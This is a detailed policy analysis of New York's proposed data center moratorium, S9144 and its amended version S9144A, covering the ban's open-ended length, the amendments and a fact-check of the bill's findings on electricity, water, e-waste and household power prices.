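The ban would therefore last at least three years and 90 days. Nixon Peabody's *New York State proposes sweeping data center moratorium and regulatory review* (2026) gives the same figure. The ban has no maximum length, because the PSC's report is the only step with a deadline. Every other step has only an earliest date.

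Food & Water Watch, which supports the bill, called it a "temporary, three-year pause", while the business groups opposing it wrote of a moratorium of "more than three" years. The opponents' phrase is closer to the bill's text, but neither phrase reflects that the ban could continue indefinitely.

S9144 would require DEC to publish its final GEIS "no sooner than" 18 months after the bill becomes law. This is unusual because legislators normally set a deadline for a study, as they did in the 2022 mining law, which gave DEC one year. A minimum could give the public time to take part and keep DEC from rushing, but DEC could take five years to publish the study without breaking the law.

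DEC could finish on time if it used the three years well. It could draft and propose regulations before July 2029, though the bill bars it from making them final until then. If the study came out on the earliest date, DEC would have 19 months to complete the rules. But the study could easily take longer. The mining law took effect in November 2022, and as of early December 2026 DEC does not appear to have published the final version of the cryptocurrency study. A data center study that took as long would still be unfinished in July 2030. If DEC issued its regulations on 31 January 2031, 18 months after the earliest date the bill allows, permits could not resume until 1 May 2031.

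The PSC could also delay the end of the ban. Permits resume only after it has taken "all actions required" under section 66-x, but the bill provides no certificate or vote to establish that it has done so. If the PSC issued orders on power lines and wholesale prices and declared itself finished, an opponent of data centers could sue, arguing that the orders did not put all the costs on the operators and that the ban was therefore still in force. Towns would not know whether they could issue permits until a court ruled. A clause letting the PSC certify that it had finished would reduce this risk.

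Neither agency would face a penalty for being slow. A developer could ask a court to order DEC to act, but without a deadline in the law, the judge would have little basis for deciding whether DEC was late. The governor appoints the DEC commissioner and, with the Senate's consent, the members of the PSC, so the length of the ban could depend heavily on how quickly a governor wanted it to end.

S9144 sets no final date for the ban, so only a new law could end it if the agencies failed to act. The lack of a date does prevent the ban from expiring before the study is ready, as the mining pause did. The sponsors could still have set a limit, for instance by ending the ban when the rules were ready or after five years, whichever came first.

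### The amended version, S9144A

The sponsors had amended the bill by 27 May 2026, when the Taxpayers Protection Alliance, which opposes it, criticized the new version in *State Bill of Shame* (2026). The bill had also gained support by then. The New York State Senate's copy of S9144A lists 17 senators as sponsors, up from two. Kelles had gained 29 co-sponsors when the Assembly printed the matching amendment, A10141A, and the Assembly's summary now lists 54.

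The amended bill widens the ban from "permits" to any "permit, certificate, license, or other form of approval" that an agency could issue for siting, building or opening a data center. The word "certificate" makes it much more likely that the ban covers a certificate of occupancy, so the owner of a nearly finished building would be worse off than under the original wording. The broader phrase might also cover tax breaks from an agency such as GCEDC, although a tax break helps pay for construction and does not authorize it.

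Another change exempts the modification, renewal or reissue of existing approvals from the ban. A developer whose building permit was about to expire could renew it and keep building. An operator might also avoid the ban by presenting an expansion as a modification of an existing permit. The 2022 law guarded against this by barring renewals that would let a mine use more electricity. S9144A has no similar limit, so the company that wanted a second 15 MW building next to its first could try to get it approved as a modification.

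The sponsors also replaced the GEIS with an "environmental impact report" and removed the reference to SEQRA. The subjects, comment period and hearings stayed largely the same, but the new report would not by itself shorten SEQRA review for later projects, as a GEIS can. A developer could therefore wait for the statewide study and still need a full review.

The change also weakens the case for studying economic benefits. In *S.10642 (Gonzalez)/A .11560 (Rules/Barrett)*, a memo mainly about the June Act, the Business Council of New York State objects that a similar report would ignore economic development, whereas SEQRA requires agencies to weigh environmental effects against social and economic ones. The same criticism applies to S9144A, whose list of subjects includes land values, property taxes and utility rates but not jobs, investment or the revenue local governments would lose during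 a pause. DEC could add these subjects, but the bill does not require it to.

Some of the additions address complaints like those at STAMP. DEC would have to study health effects and pollution in disadvantaged communities, a category defined in the state climate law, and on the lands of recognized Indigenous nations within ten miles of a data center. The Tonawanda Seneca Nation's reservation borders STAMP, so it would fall within that distance. But S9144A's provisions on the regulations direct DEC to avoid burdens on disadvantaged communities and do not mention Indigenous nations. The Business Council calls the same ten-mile distance in the June Act arbitrary and notes that existing law already requires agencies to consider disproportionate harm to disadvantaged communities.

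DEC would have to consult the Department of Health on both the report and the regulations, and it could issue the regulations only after completing the report. The original bill required only that the study "inform" the regulations, so the new wording ties the end of the ban more firmly to the study's completion. The regulations would add to existing water and air pollution rules rather than replace them.

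The amendment also addresses data centers supplied by the state's public power authorities. The PSC does not regulate those authorities as it does private utilities, so its orders on electricity costs might not have covered these data centers. S9144A extends section 66-x to the Long Island Power Authority. It also adds a clause to the law governing the New York Power Authority, which sells hydropower to large industrial customers, although the bill's title mentions only Long Island.

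The sponsors did not change the 20 MW threshold, the findings or the earliest dates, and they did not add a maximum length for the moratorium. They also left a small citation error in both houses' versions. Where the bill describes the renewable power that data centers must use, it refers to "section sixty-p" of the Public Service Law, as the line-numbered text of A10141A from the New York State Senate shows. Elsewhere it correctly cites section 66-p, which contains the state's renewable energy program. A court would probably see what the drafters meant, and an amendment could easily fix the error.

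## The electricity, water and waste projections in the bill

S9144 opens with ten findings. One restates the state's environmental policy, and another cites a Bloomberg analysis of electricity prices. The other eight cite no sources, but most of their numbers match published work, and several match fact sheets by Food & Water Watch, which coordinated the campaign for a moratorium. In several cases the drafters copied a number correctly but misstated what it refers to.

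### The national electricity figure

According to finding 2, a "projected tripling of data centers across the nation in the next five years" would make them use more electricity than 28 million households. The household figure probably comes from Food & Water Watch's *A No Brainer* (2025). The group took an estimate by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, that AI servers in the United States could use about 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2028. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. At the national average of 10,566 kilowatt-hours per home:

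300 billion kWh ÷ 10,566 kWh = 28.4 million households

The arithmetic is correct, but the 300 TWh covers only AI servers. The tripling is a separate projection. Food & Water Watch's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a web article based on the same fact sheet, describes it as a possible tripling of "AI server and data center energy demand". The drafters seem to have merged the two statements and dropped the word "energy".

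New data centers are so much larger than old ones that demand could triple with far fewer than three times as many buildings. *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) covers 2,132 U.S. sites, half of which had a capacity of 4.5 MW or less. Large projects now waiting to connect to New York's grid average about 250 MW.

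If energy use did triple, the figure of 28 million households would be much too low. U.S. data centers used 192 TWh in 2024, as much as 18 million average homes, and three times that is about 55 million homes. Food & Water Watch reached the same total a month after the senators introduced the bill, in *The Urgent Case Against Data Centers* (2026), which put possible demand from all data centers at 580 TWh in 2028, or over 55 million households.

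The laboratory estimated that data centers used about 4.4 percent of U.S. electricity in 2023 and would use between 6.7 and 12 percent in 2028, so a near-tripling is the top of its range. The low end is roughly 324 TWh, enough for 31 million households, so "more than 28 million" households would hold even then. *Environmental and Economic Implications of Artificial Intelligence Data Centers* (2026) cites a newer projection of 9 to 17 percent by 2030. Such projections may be too high. Grid Strategies' *National Load Growth Report 2025* (2025) concludes that utilities probably overstate the growth in demand from data centers.

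### New York's 9,000 megawatts

Finding 3, the one about New York itself, describes a projected increase in data center electricity use of "more than 9,000 MW", which it equates with "approximately double" the use of all the state's households.

The 9,000 MW figure probably comes from a December 2025 news report. *New York data center surge presents economic development conundrum* (French, 2025) reported that large new users were seeking more than 12,000 MW in New York and that potential AI data centers accounted for more than three-quarters of it. Three-quarters of 12,000 MW is 9,000 MW. If that is the source, the figure is the total that developers had requested, not a projection of how much New York would use.

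The comparison with households is also wrong. If the data centers ran at full load all year, they would use:

9,000 MW × 8,760 hours = 78.8 million MWh, or 78.8 TWh

The state had about 7.8 million households in 2025, according to NYISO's *2026 Gold Book Forecast Graphs* (2026). At the federal average of 6,852 kilowatt-hours per residential customer, those households would use 53.4 TWh a year. The data centers would use about 1.5 times as much. Food & Water Watch, the bill's leading supporter, has published the same ratio based on federal electricity data, and it is lower than the one in the bill.

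The ratio is lower at realistic load factors. Guidi and colleagues used a load factor of 75 percent in 2024. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), which covers the largest sites, used 58 percent as its central case and tested values from 48 to 70 percent.

| Average use as a share of 9,000 MW | Electricity per year | Compared with all New York households |
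|---|---|---|
| 100% | 78.8 TWh | 1.48 times |
| 80% | 63.1 TWh | 1.18 times |
| 75% | 59.1 TWh | 1.11 times |
| 58% | 45.7 TWh | 0.86 times |
| 48% | 37.8 TWh | 0.71 times |

The figures in the lower rows may be too low for New York's proposed data centers. The researchers compared average use with the most a building's electrical equipment could deliver, and a developer may ask the grid for less than that. AI training also keeps chips busier than most other work. But even the figure in the highest row is well short of double.

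The sponsors may have used the total for all large projects in the queue instead of the total for data centers. All 12,000 MW of those projects, including factories, would use 105 TWh a year if they ran constantly, or 1.97 times household use. "Approximately double" is too high for the data centers alone, which account for 9,000 MW.

Senator Gonzalez made a similar mistake at a rally for the bill, saying that "48 data centers" in the queue had requested 11 GW, equal to the usage of 11 million households (Food & Water Watch's *Lawmakers, Advocates and Alarmed New Yorkers Rally for AI Data Center Moratorium*). The 48 projects were large loads of all kinds. Her household figure was also too low for New York, where 11 GW running constantly would supply 14 million households at the state's average rate of use.

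### Why the queue is not a forecast

The queue has grown very quickly. The table combines figures from NYISO's web page on large projects, NYISO's (2025) comments on a proposed federal rule, *NYISO Summary of Interconnection Changes* (2026), and Regional Plan Association's *Reviewing NYISO’s Power Trends Report*.

| Date | Large projects in the queue | Power requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 6 | 1,045 MW |
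| July 2025 | 29 | 6,055 MW |
| 21 November 2025 | more than 40 | more than 10,000 MW |
| 31 December 2025 | 48 | about 12,000 MW |
| May 2026 | 51 | 12,670 MW |

Requests roughly doubled in the second half of 2025 and then leveled off. Developers filed applications for more than 8 GW during 2025, according to the *2025 State of the Market Report* (2026) by NYISO's market monitoring unit.

Only about 500 MW of large loads entered service in New York over the past decade, most of them cryptocurrency mines. That doesn't give a useful completion rate, because most of the projects now in the queue applied in 2025 and have not had time to succeed or fail. The Market Monitoring Unit for NYISO, the state's grid operator, concludes that NYISO cannot predict how many developers will eventually build.

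Texas has the same problem on a larger scale. Its grid operator's queue of large customers grew from 63 GW at the end of 2024 to about 226 GW in November 2025, according to Latitude Media's *ERCOT’s large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*. Over roughly the same period, power companies there added about 23 GW of generation. At that pace, Texas could not connect most of those customers even if all of them intended to build.

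NYISO's forecast is much lower than its queue. In slides, NYISO (2025) projected 2,567 MW of large-load demand by 2035 in its baseline and more than 4,000 MW in other scenarios. At full load, the baseline would use 22.5 TWh a year, about 42 percent of what New York households use, and 4,000 MW would use about 66 percent. These totals include chip factories and other industry, so the data center share is smaller. The April 2026 forecast again counts only certain projects from the queue, plus some demand from projects outside it.

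The queue also leaves out some data centers. A project that connects to local lines doesn't have to enter the queue unless it needs more than 80 MW, so a 50 MW site on a local line would not appear in NYISO's total, although S9144 would stop its permits.

Even the lower forecast would be a large change for New York. The energy data company Modo Energy (2026) calculated from NYISO's baseline that large loads account for all 10.8 TWh of expected growth in the state's electricity demand through 2030. Without them, demand would fall slightly.

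The grid has little room for that growth. Since 2019, plants totaling 4.4 GW have shut down and developers have added only 2.9 GW, according to NYISO's *Power Trends 2026* (2026). The baseline summer margin, the capacity left after meeting expected needs, had shrunk from 2,227 MW to 417 MW by 2026. The 635 MW proposal in Massena would by itself exceed that margin unless new supply arrived at the same time.

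NYISO also studies each large project's effect on the transmission system, but it does not assess whether the state will have enough power plants to supply all of them together. Developers then negotiate a connection agreement with the local transmission owner, and NYISO is not a party to it. There is no formal process for warning state and local authorities when another connection would undermine reliability. These gaps are a stronger argument for the sponsors' proposal to study cumulative effects than the 9,000 MW figure is.

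The projections do not necessarily support a ban on permits. NYISO's Market Monitoring Unit recommends that NYISO publish how much inflexible demand each part of the grid can take before reliability suffers, so that authorities can limit connections or attach conditions to them. It also wants faster and cheaper connections for customers who agree to cut their use when power is short. The developers of most large projects in the queue have indicated that they plan neither to do this nor to build their own power plants.

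### Fossil power and the 48 percent figure

According to Finding 4, fossil fuels generate 56 percent of the electricity that data centers use, and that electricity's carbon intensity is 48 percent above the national average. Carbon intensity is the amount of carbon dioxide that power plants emit for each kilowatt-hour. Both numbers match the 2024 study by Guidi and colleagues.

The researchers could not observe which power plants supply a data center, because electricity from all plants mixes on the grid. They estimated it in four steps:

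1. They collected the location and power capacity of 2,132 data centers, using a statistical model to fill in the capacity of 337 of them.
2. They assumed that each site used 75 percent of its capacity all year, which gave a total of 193 TWh.
3. They assigned each site to its balancing authority, the body that matches supply and demand in a region, and divided the site's electricity among the region's power plants in proportion to what each plant generated.
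4. They added up the emissions that went with each plant's share.

Fossil fuels supplied 56 percent of the electricity, including 16 percent from coal. The electricity produced an average of 548 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour, compared with a national average of 369 grams.

The 56 percent figure for fossil fuels looks sound. In an IEA breakdown that Food & Water Watch cites, natural gas supplies over 40 percent of data center electricity and coal supplies 15 percent. But the figure does not support the bill's claim that data centers "disproportionately use fossil fuels". Fossil fuels produced about 60 percent of all U.S. electricity in 2023, so by this measure data centers relied on them slightly less than U.S. electricity users overall.

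The 48 percent is harder to believe, because it does not fit the study's own fuel mix. Coal plants emit roughly 1,000 grams per kilowatt-hour and gas plants roughly 430. If 16 percent of the electricity came from coal and the other 40 percent of fossil power came from gas:

(0.16 × 1,000) + (0.40 × 430) = 332 grams per kilowatt-hour

That is below the national average and far below 548. The same rough method gives about 345 grams for the whole country, close to the official figure, so the method is roughly accurate. The study's figure for California, about 373 grams, also looks too high, because the state burns almost no coal and gets much of its power from renewable sources. A grid that ran entirely on gas would emit only about 430.

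One possible cause of the mismatch is that the researchers averaged emissions over fossil plants alone, which would raise every region's figure. The 2026 study again found a carbon intensity 48 percent above average, this time for 403 hyperscale sites that got 54 percent of their power from fossil fuels. This does not settle the matter, because Guidi and colleagues used much the same method and got the same mismatch. For PJM, the grid operator whose territory includes Virginia, they report 535 grams from a power mix that should produce about 330.

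A national average would be a poor guide to New York in any case. Upstate New York gets much of its power from hydroelectric and nuclear plants, so a data center there would look clean under the study's method. But those plants already run about as much as they can, so gas plants would probably meet most of the additional demand, at least until developers built something else. At 430 grams, that extra power would be about 17 percent more carbon-intensive than the national average, and the sponsors could have used this comparison instead of the 48 percent figure.

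### Renewable power and the climate targets

Many technology companies buy renewable power for their data centers, but according to Finding 5, data centers often "capture" new renewable projects that would otherwise have let fossil plants close or run less.

Whether this is true depends on what would have happened without the data center. Suppose a wind farm generates 1 million MWh a year and a new data center buys all of it.

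- If the developer would have built the wind farm anyway, its power would have replaced 1 million MWh from gas plants. The data center uses that power instead, so the gas plants keep running.
- If the developer built the wind farm only because the data center agreed to buy the power, the gas plants run as much as they would have with neither project.

A data center whose owner has bought enough wind power to match its annual electricity use may still draw power from gas plants on calm nights.

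The finding is plausible in New York because the state has struggled to build power plants of any kind. According to NYISO, only seven generating projects, totaling 3,493 MW, had begun construction by 2025 since the 2019 climate law. If permits and grid connections limit how much developers can build, a data center's money may not produce an extra wind farm. The frequency implied by "often" is still unproven. Food & Water Watch makes the same claim, citing a study of fossil fuel displacement across developed countries and a data center company's web page, but it gives no count of data center contracts and what each one displaced.

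There is better evidence that rising demand keeps old plants open. Food & Water Watch cites a Reuters report that plant owners in PJM postponed or canceled 60 percent of scheduled oil, gas and coal plant retirements. However, PJM has far more data centers than New York, and the report does not show that data centers took renewable power from other customers.

Finding 6 states without qualification that data center growth "is inconsistent with New York's climate commitments". More demand does make the commitments harder to meet. Under New York's target of 70 percent renewable electricity, the 2,567 MW of large loads in NYISO's baseline would need 15.7 TWh of renewable power a year if they ran at full load. The seven projects under way would produce about 9.2 TWh a year if all were wind and solar farms running at 30 percent of capacity on average.

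The state could still meet the targets while data centers expand if developers added enough new clean power. S9144 is based on the same assumption, since it would let construction resume under rules that require some renewable supply. The sponsors also wrote the finding before the legislature relaxed the climate law's emissions limits in May 2026.

### Water for cooling

The weakest number in the bill is the one in finding 8, which equates the cooling water for a tripled data center industry with the water use of 18.5 million households. Food & Water Watch produced the household figure in the same 2025 fact sheet, starting from the same 300 TWh for AI servers. It multiplied this by the most water that cooling consumes per kilowatt-hour:

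300 billion kWh × 2.4 gallons = 720 billion gallons a year

The fact sheet qualifies 2.4 gallons with "up to" and the result with "as much as", but the bill includes neither phrase. A site using evaporative cooling might approach the maximum in hot weather, but no one expects the national average to be that high.

National estimates are far lower. *Energy and Water*, a website on AI's use of resources, puts direct water use at U.S. data centers at 17 billion gallons in 2023. That is about 0.1 gallon per kilowatt-hour, roughly one twenty-fifth of the rate in the fact sheet. The IEA's estimate of 190,000 gallons a day on site for a 100 MW data center is close to that, at 0.08 gallon per kilowatt-hour. *Energy and Water* also gives a projection of 40 to 73 billion gallons for future direct use. The 720 billion gallons behind the bill's claim is 10 to 18 times as much.

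The household comparison inflates the claim further. If 720 billion gallons a year supplied 18.5 million households, each would get about 107 gallons a day. Food & Water Watch based this figure on a recommended California standard for indoor use, which leaves out lawns, pools and gardens. *Energy and Water* uses a figure of about 290 gallons a day for a household's total use. At that rate, 720 billion gallons would supply 6.8 million households, and the projected 40 to 73 billion gallons would supply about 380,000 to 690,000.

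The bill's figure of 720 billion gallons would be a fair estimate for a tripled industry if it included the water that power plants consume, mostly for cooling, to generate data centers' electricity. *Energy and Water* estimates that this was 211 billion gallons in 2023. Adding the 17 billion gallons used on site gives 228 billion, and tripling that gives 684 billion. But Finding 8 describes the figure as water "just for cooling the servers", which excludes power plants.

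Estimates of the power-plant share also vary. It is 93 percent of the total in the 2023 figures above, about 71 percent in a study that Food & Water Watch cites, and about 64 percent in the IEA's estimate. The share depends on which plants supply the power, since wind and solar farms consume very little water while nuclear plants consume a great deal.

Water figures can also be confusing because some measure water withdrawn and others measure water consumed. A site withdraws water from a river, lake or public supply, and consumes the part that evaporates or otherwise does not return. Food & Water Watch reports that Google, Microsoft and Meta withdrew 580 billion gallons for power and cooling in 2022. That is more than twice the 228 billion gallons that all U.S. data centers and their power plants consumed in 2023. Both figures can be correct because power plants return much of the water they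 withdraw.

Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *New York* (2026) puts data centers at 0.2 percent of New York State's water consumption in 2025. The group opposes the moratorium, and the figure covers only existing sites, which are few and small compared with those in the queue. But the state's climate does reduce the need for water. For most of the year, outside air is cool enough to carry away much of the heat, so operators can use evaporative cooling only on the hottest days. TeraWulf plans to do this in Lansing, using up to 700,000 gallons a day in very hot weather.

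Local water systems have to plan for that peak. On a hot day, the Lansing site could use as much water as about 2,400 average American households, at a time when residents also use more. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) describes a data center in Newton County, Georgia, whose developer requested 6 million gallons a day, possibly all of the county's spare supply. A statewide share of 0.2 percent or a national total would not help a town in that position plan its supply.

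Some companies promote "closed-loop" cooling, which recirculates the same water. Food & Water Watch calls the claim that such systems consume no water "clever advertising". It points out that many still evaporate some water, that leaks and flushing require refills, and that systems cooled by fans use more electricity. The extra electricity use is smaller in a cool climate. A state could regulate cooling without stopping construction. Scientific American reports that southern Nevada's water authority backed a moratorium on evaporative cooling in new commercial buildings.

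### Electronic waste

Finding 10 states that AI hardware lasts two to five years and that the AI boom will generate "up to 5 million tons of e-waste annually by 2030". The e-waste figure almost certainly comes from a 2024 study in *Nature Computational Science* led by Peng Wang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In that study, 5 million tons is the total for several years, not the amount per year.

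The researchers estimated how much computing power companies would need to train and run large language models, the technology behind chatbots. From this they calculated how many servers companies would need and how much e-waste operators would create by replacing them. Their scenarios varied how fast AI grew, how often operators replaced servers and whether governments restricted chip exports. They projected a total of 1.2 to 5 million metric tons of e-waste between 2020 and 2030, according to the publisher's release on Scimex, *Generative AI could create 1,000 times more e-waste by 2030*. Physics World's *Generative AI has an electronic waste problem, researchers warn* describes 5 million tons as the worst case.

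The study also gives an annual figure, which rises from 2,600 tons in 2023 to as much as 2.5 million tons in 2030, according to IET's *Generative AI technology is creating a growing e-waste problem, study warns*. Asaf Tzachor, a co-author, gave Frontline the same upper figure and said it assumed no effort to reduce waste. The bill therefore overstates the upper figure for 2030 by a factor of two.

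The Jerusalem Post made the same mistake before the bill's drafters did. Its article on the study opened with "5 million tons" a year, then gave the correct total in the next paragraph. Scientific American's *Generative AI Is Poised to Worsen the E-Waste Crisis* reported the figure correctly.

The estimate also covers the whole world, so it does not show how much waste New York would have to handle. When they announced the bill, its sponsors warned that data center waste could fill the state's scarce landfill space. Whether it does depends on where operators send old equipment and how much they resell or recycle. Reuse, repair and recycling could cut the waste by up to 86 percent, according to the study. That finding supports disposal rules more than it supports a pause of any particular length.

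The lifespan of two to five years is reasonable but not well documented. Food & Water Watch gives about five years for servers and one to three for chips. The chip figure comes from a news report quoting an unnamed Google architect. A company may also replace a working chip because a newer one does more with the same electricity, and can then sell the old one.

### Farmland and property taxes

Finding 9 states, without giving figures, that data centers convert farmland, woodland and other land to industrial use and drive up land values and property taxes. Some projects do convert land. A proposal in South Whitehall Township, Pennsylvania, would spread six buildings over 410 acres, and opponents of TeraWulf's project in Lansing say it would clear woodland. But TeraWulf would also reuse a power plant site, and STAMP was already an industrial park. The sponsors do not estimate how much New York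 farmland is at risk.

A data center could raise or lower its neighbors' property taxes. If it raises nearby land values, neighbors may face higher assessments. If it pays full property tax, it also adds to the tax base, which lets a town collect the same revenue at a lower rate. Tax breaks like those at STAMP reduce that benefit. The bill presents its property tax claim as a finding, but it also requires DEC to study these effects.

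### The findings compared with their sources

| Claim in S9144 | Likely source | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Finding 2: tripled data centers would use more power than 28 million households | Food & Water Watch, from a federal laboratory's estimate for AI servers | True but mismatched: a tripling of all data center energy use would equal about 55 million households |
| Finding 3: a projected increase of more than 9,000 MW in New York | French, from developers' requests | Wrong as a projection: NYISO's 2025 baseline was 2,567 MW by 2035 for all large loads |
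| Finding 3: 9,000 MW is about double household use | None found; possibly a confusion with the whole 12,000 MW queue | Wrong: about 1.5 times at full load, and 0.7 to 1.2 times at lower load factors |
| Finding 4: 56 percent fossil power | Guidi and colleagues | Correct, but not disproportionate: the national share was about 60 percent |
| Finding 4: carbon intensity 48 percent above average | Guidi and colleagues | Copied correctly, but inconsistent with the study's own fuel mix |
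| Finding 5: data centers often capture renewable power that would have replaced fossil plants | Food & Water Watch makes the same argument | Plausible in New York; "often" is unproven |
| Finding 6: growth is inconsistent with the state's climate commitments | None found | Too absolute: growth makes the targets harder to meet |
| Finding 8: cooling would use as much water as 18.5 million households | Food & Water Watch, using a maximum rate | Far too high: 10 to 18 times the projected direct use |
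| Finding 9: data centers consume farmland and raise land values and property taxes | None found | True of land at some sites; the tax effect is uncertain |
| Finding 10: up to 5 million tons of e-waste a year by 2030 | Wang's study in *Nature Computational Science* | Wrong: 5 million tons is a worldwide total for 2020–2030, and the worst-case annual figure is 2.5 million |

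## Whether data centers raise household electricity bills

The main economic claim in S9144 is in Finding 7, which cites a Bloomberg analysis in which 70 percent of the locations with rising wholesale electricity prices were within 50 miles of "significant data center activity". The finding also states that household rates rose 13 percent nationally in 2025, "largely driven by the development of data centers". The text published by the New York State Senate gives no title or date for the analysis and no source for the 13 percent. The Bloomberg figure cannot show that data centers caused the price increases, and 13 percent is about twice the actual increase in household rates. There is better evidence, but its results vary greatly by region.

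### What Bloomberg measured

Bloomberg published the analysis, *AI Data Centers Are Sending Power Bills Soaring*, on 29 September 2025. Its reporters reviewed prices at tens of thousands of locations, according to Semafor's *AI data centers drive surge in US electricity costs* (2025). They used data from the analytics firms Grid Status and DC Byte, according to Futurism's *AI Data Centers Are Skyrocketing Regular People’s Energy Bills*. Each location was a node, a point on the grid with its own wholesale price. Prices differ between nodes partly because crowded transmission lines can keep cheap power from reaching some places.

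*How much have data centers increased electricity prices?* (McCullough 2026) reports that wholesale prices at some grid nodes near data centers were 267 percent higher in April 2025 than in April 2020. But wholesale prices affect only the supply part of a household bill, which is about 30 to 50 percent of the total. If the supply cost doubled and the utility passed on the full increase, the bill would rise by 30 to 50 percent. Senator Elizabeth Warren overlooked this when she said that bills near large data centers had gone up by as much as 267 percent.

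The bill also does not give the share of all nodes that are within 50 miles of a data center, which is needed to interpret the 70 percent figure. If that share is also 70 percent, prices rose no more often near data centers than elsewhere. A circle with a 50-mile radius covers about 7,850 square miles, an area larger than Connecticut. According to Pew Research figures in USAFacts' *Are AI data centers driving up your electric bill?*, about 38 percent of Americans live within five miles of a data center, so the share of Americans living within 50 miles must be much higher.

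Data centers also cluster near big cities and along fiber-optic routes (Kay, Reaser and Taylor 2026, *Processing Power*), where power may be expensive for other reasons. Comparisons that start in April 2020 also start from low prices, because pandemic lockdowns had cut demand and natural gas was cheap. Prices would have risen from that level in many places even without new data centers.

A fairer test, though still a correlational one, compares prices at nodes near data centers with prices at nodes far away. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara, 2026) reports one such comparison, which found local prices up to 20 percent higher near data centers than at places more than 150 miles away. The paper is a Columbia University review that Google's charitable arm helped fund.

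### The 13 percent increase

The 13 percent figure probably comes from federal monthly data. In late 2025 the advocacy group Climate Power, citing the Energy Information Administration, reported that household electricity prices had risen 13 percent since Donald Trump took office that January (*ICYMI*, 2025). An E&E News article quoted by KFGO (2025) gives an increase of 12.5 percent since January based on the monthly data, but 5 percent from 2024 to 2025 based on the annual data.

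The two differ because household prices move with the seasons. The average price per kilowatt-hour is usually low in January, partly because heating raises electricity use, which spreads fixed monthly charges over more kilowatt-hours. Households paid 18.83 cents per kilowatt-hour in April 2026, up 7.3 percent from 17.55 cents in April 2025, according to federal data in Common Dreams (2026). The same article reports an increase of more than 18 percent since January 2025. These figures imply that the price rose about 10 percent between January and April 2025 alone, far too fast for new data centers to be the main cause.

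Official consumer price data also point to a rise in electricity prices of about 5 percent in 2025, about twice the 2.7 percent inflation rate, according to Governing's *Map*. The Kleinman Center for Energy Policy's *Ratepayer Protection Pledge* gives 7.1 percent. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that average rates for all customers rose 2.6 percent after inflation, according to Utility Dive (2026).

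Researchers disagree about how much of that rise data centers caused. The Kleinman Center holds them largely responsible. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) instead describes a mix of causes that varies by region, including gas prices, grid spending, inflation, storm repairs and wildfire prevention.

### Wholesale energy prices

Grid operators generally use the cheapest available power plants first, and the most expensive plant they need sets the price for all of them. A new data center can therefore raise the price of every megawatt-hour, especially when supply is tight.

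Kay and her or his co-authors estimated this effect with a model of 3,368 fossil-fuel generating units.

Kay and colleagues simulated meeting electricity demand with the cheapest generating units for each hour from 2021 to late 2025, both with and without data centers. They found that data centers had raised wholesale electricity prices by 2 to 6 percent on average nationwide. The range is wide because nobody outside the industry knows how close to full capacity most data centers run.

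By the third quarter of 2025, data centers had raised energy prices by about $0.50 to $2.00 per megawatt-hour, or 0.05 to 0.2 cents per kilowatt-hour. That is at most about 1.1 percent of what households paid per kilowatt-hour in April 2025, and it is the effect of all existing data centers, not only those that opened that year. This increase therefore cannot account for most of the national rise in household electricity prices in 2025.

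The increase varies widely by region. In the area that includes northern Virginia, which has the country's densest cluster of data centers, the middle estimates are about $5 per megawatt-hour, or more than 10 percent. In Texas, which has the second most data centers, the increase was less than $1, probably because developers there built so many power plants. The model uses the same power plants with and without data centers, so it does not measure how much plants built to serve data centers have held prices down.

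Kay and colleagues project that wholesale electricity prices in 2028 could be about 20 percent higher with moderate data center construction than with no data centers. Prices could be 50 percent higher if companies build every data center they have proposed and run them all constantly, though Kay and colleagues call this highly improbable.

### Capacity prices in PJM

The best evidence that data centers raise costs comes from PJM, the grid operator for all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to commit to being available in a future year. Its independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, estimates how much data center demand has added to the cost of these auctions.

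The prices below come from the State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026), and the costs are the monitor's estimates. The estimate for 2026/27 is the monitor's four-auction total minus the other three estimates.

| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Cost attributed to data centers |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 | not estimated |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 | $9.3 billion |
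| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $7.3 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $6.5 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $6.3 billion |

The monitor's president told Utility Dive that the four estimates add up to $29.4 billion, or 46 percent of all capacity charges in those auctions. Price caps held down the last three results, so the cost could have been higher. Without the cap, the price in one auction would have reached nearly $530, according to Rivera Rivota and colleagues.

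For the first seven months of 2026, the monitor put the capacity cost of data centers at $10.48 per megawatt-hour, or 9 percent of the wholesale price of power (Utility Dive, 2026). A household using the national average of about 880 kilowatt-hours a month would pay $9.22 a month of this cost if its utility passed it on in full and spread it evenly. Some households would pay less because utilities that own power plants or have long-term contracts do not pay the auction price for all their capacity (PJM, 2026).

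In the December 2025 auction, $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion attributed to data centers was for sites that companies had not yet built but that could open by the delivery year, Utility Dive reported. If some never open, customers will have paid higher prices because of a wrong forecast. High prices should eventually attract new power plants, but the New Jersey investigation found that uncertainty about data center growth and PJM's rules was discouraging investors.

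Data centers are also only part of the reason for PJM's higher prices. Monitoring Analytics (2026) reported that the total cost of wholesale power rose 50.3 percent from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. Its figures imply that capacity accounted for about a third of that rise and energy for about three-fifths. Average demand grew only about 2 percent over a similar period, so fuel prices and weather probably explain much of the increase in energy costs.

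### Transmission lines and canceled projects

A large data center may need new transmission lines as well as its own connection. If the utility classes those lines as improvements to the whole grid, it can spread their cost over all customers. In 2024, utilities in seven PJM states charged customers $4.3 billion for transmission projects needed to connect data centers, according to an analysis that Rivera Rivota and colleagues summarize. This figure is not the net cost to households, because data centers also pay transmission charges, which help cover the cost of older lines.

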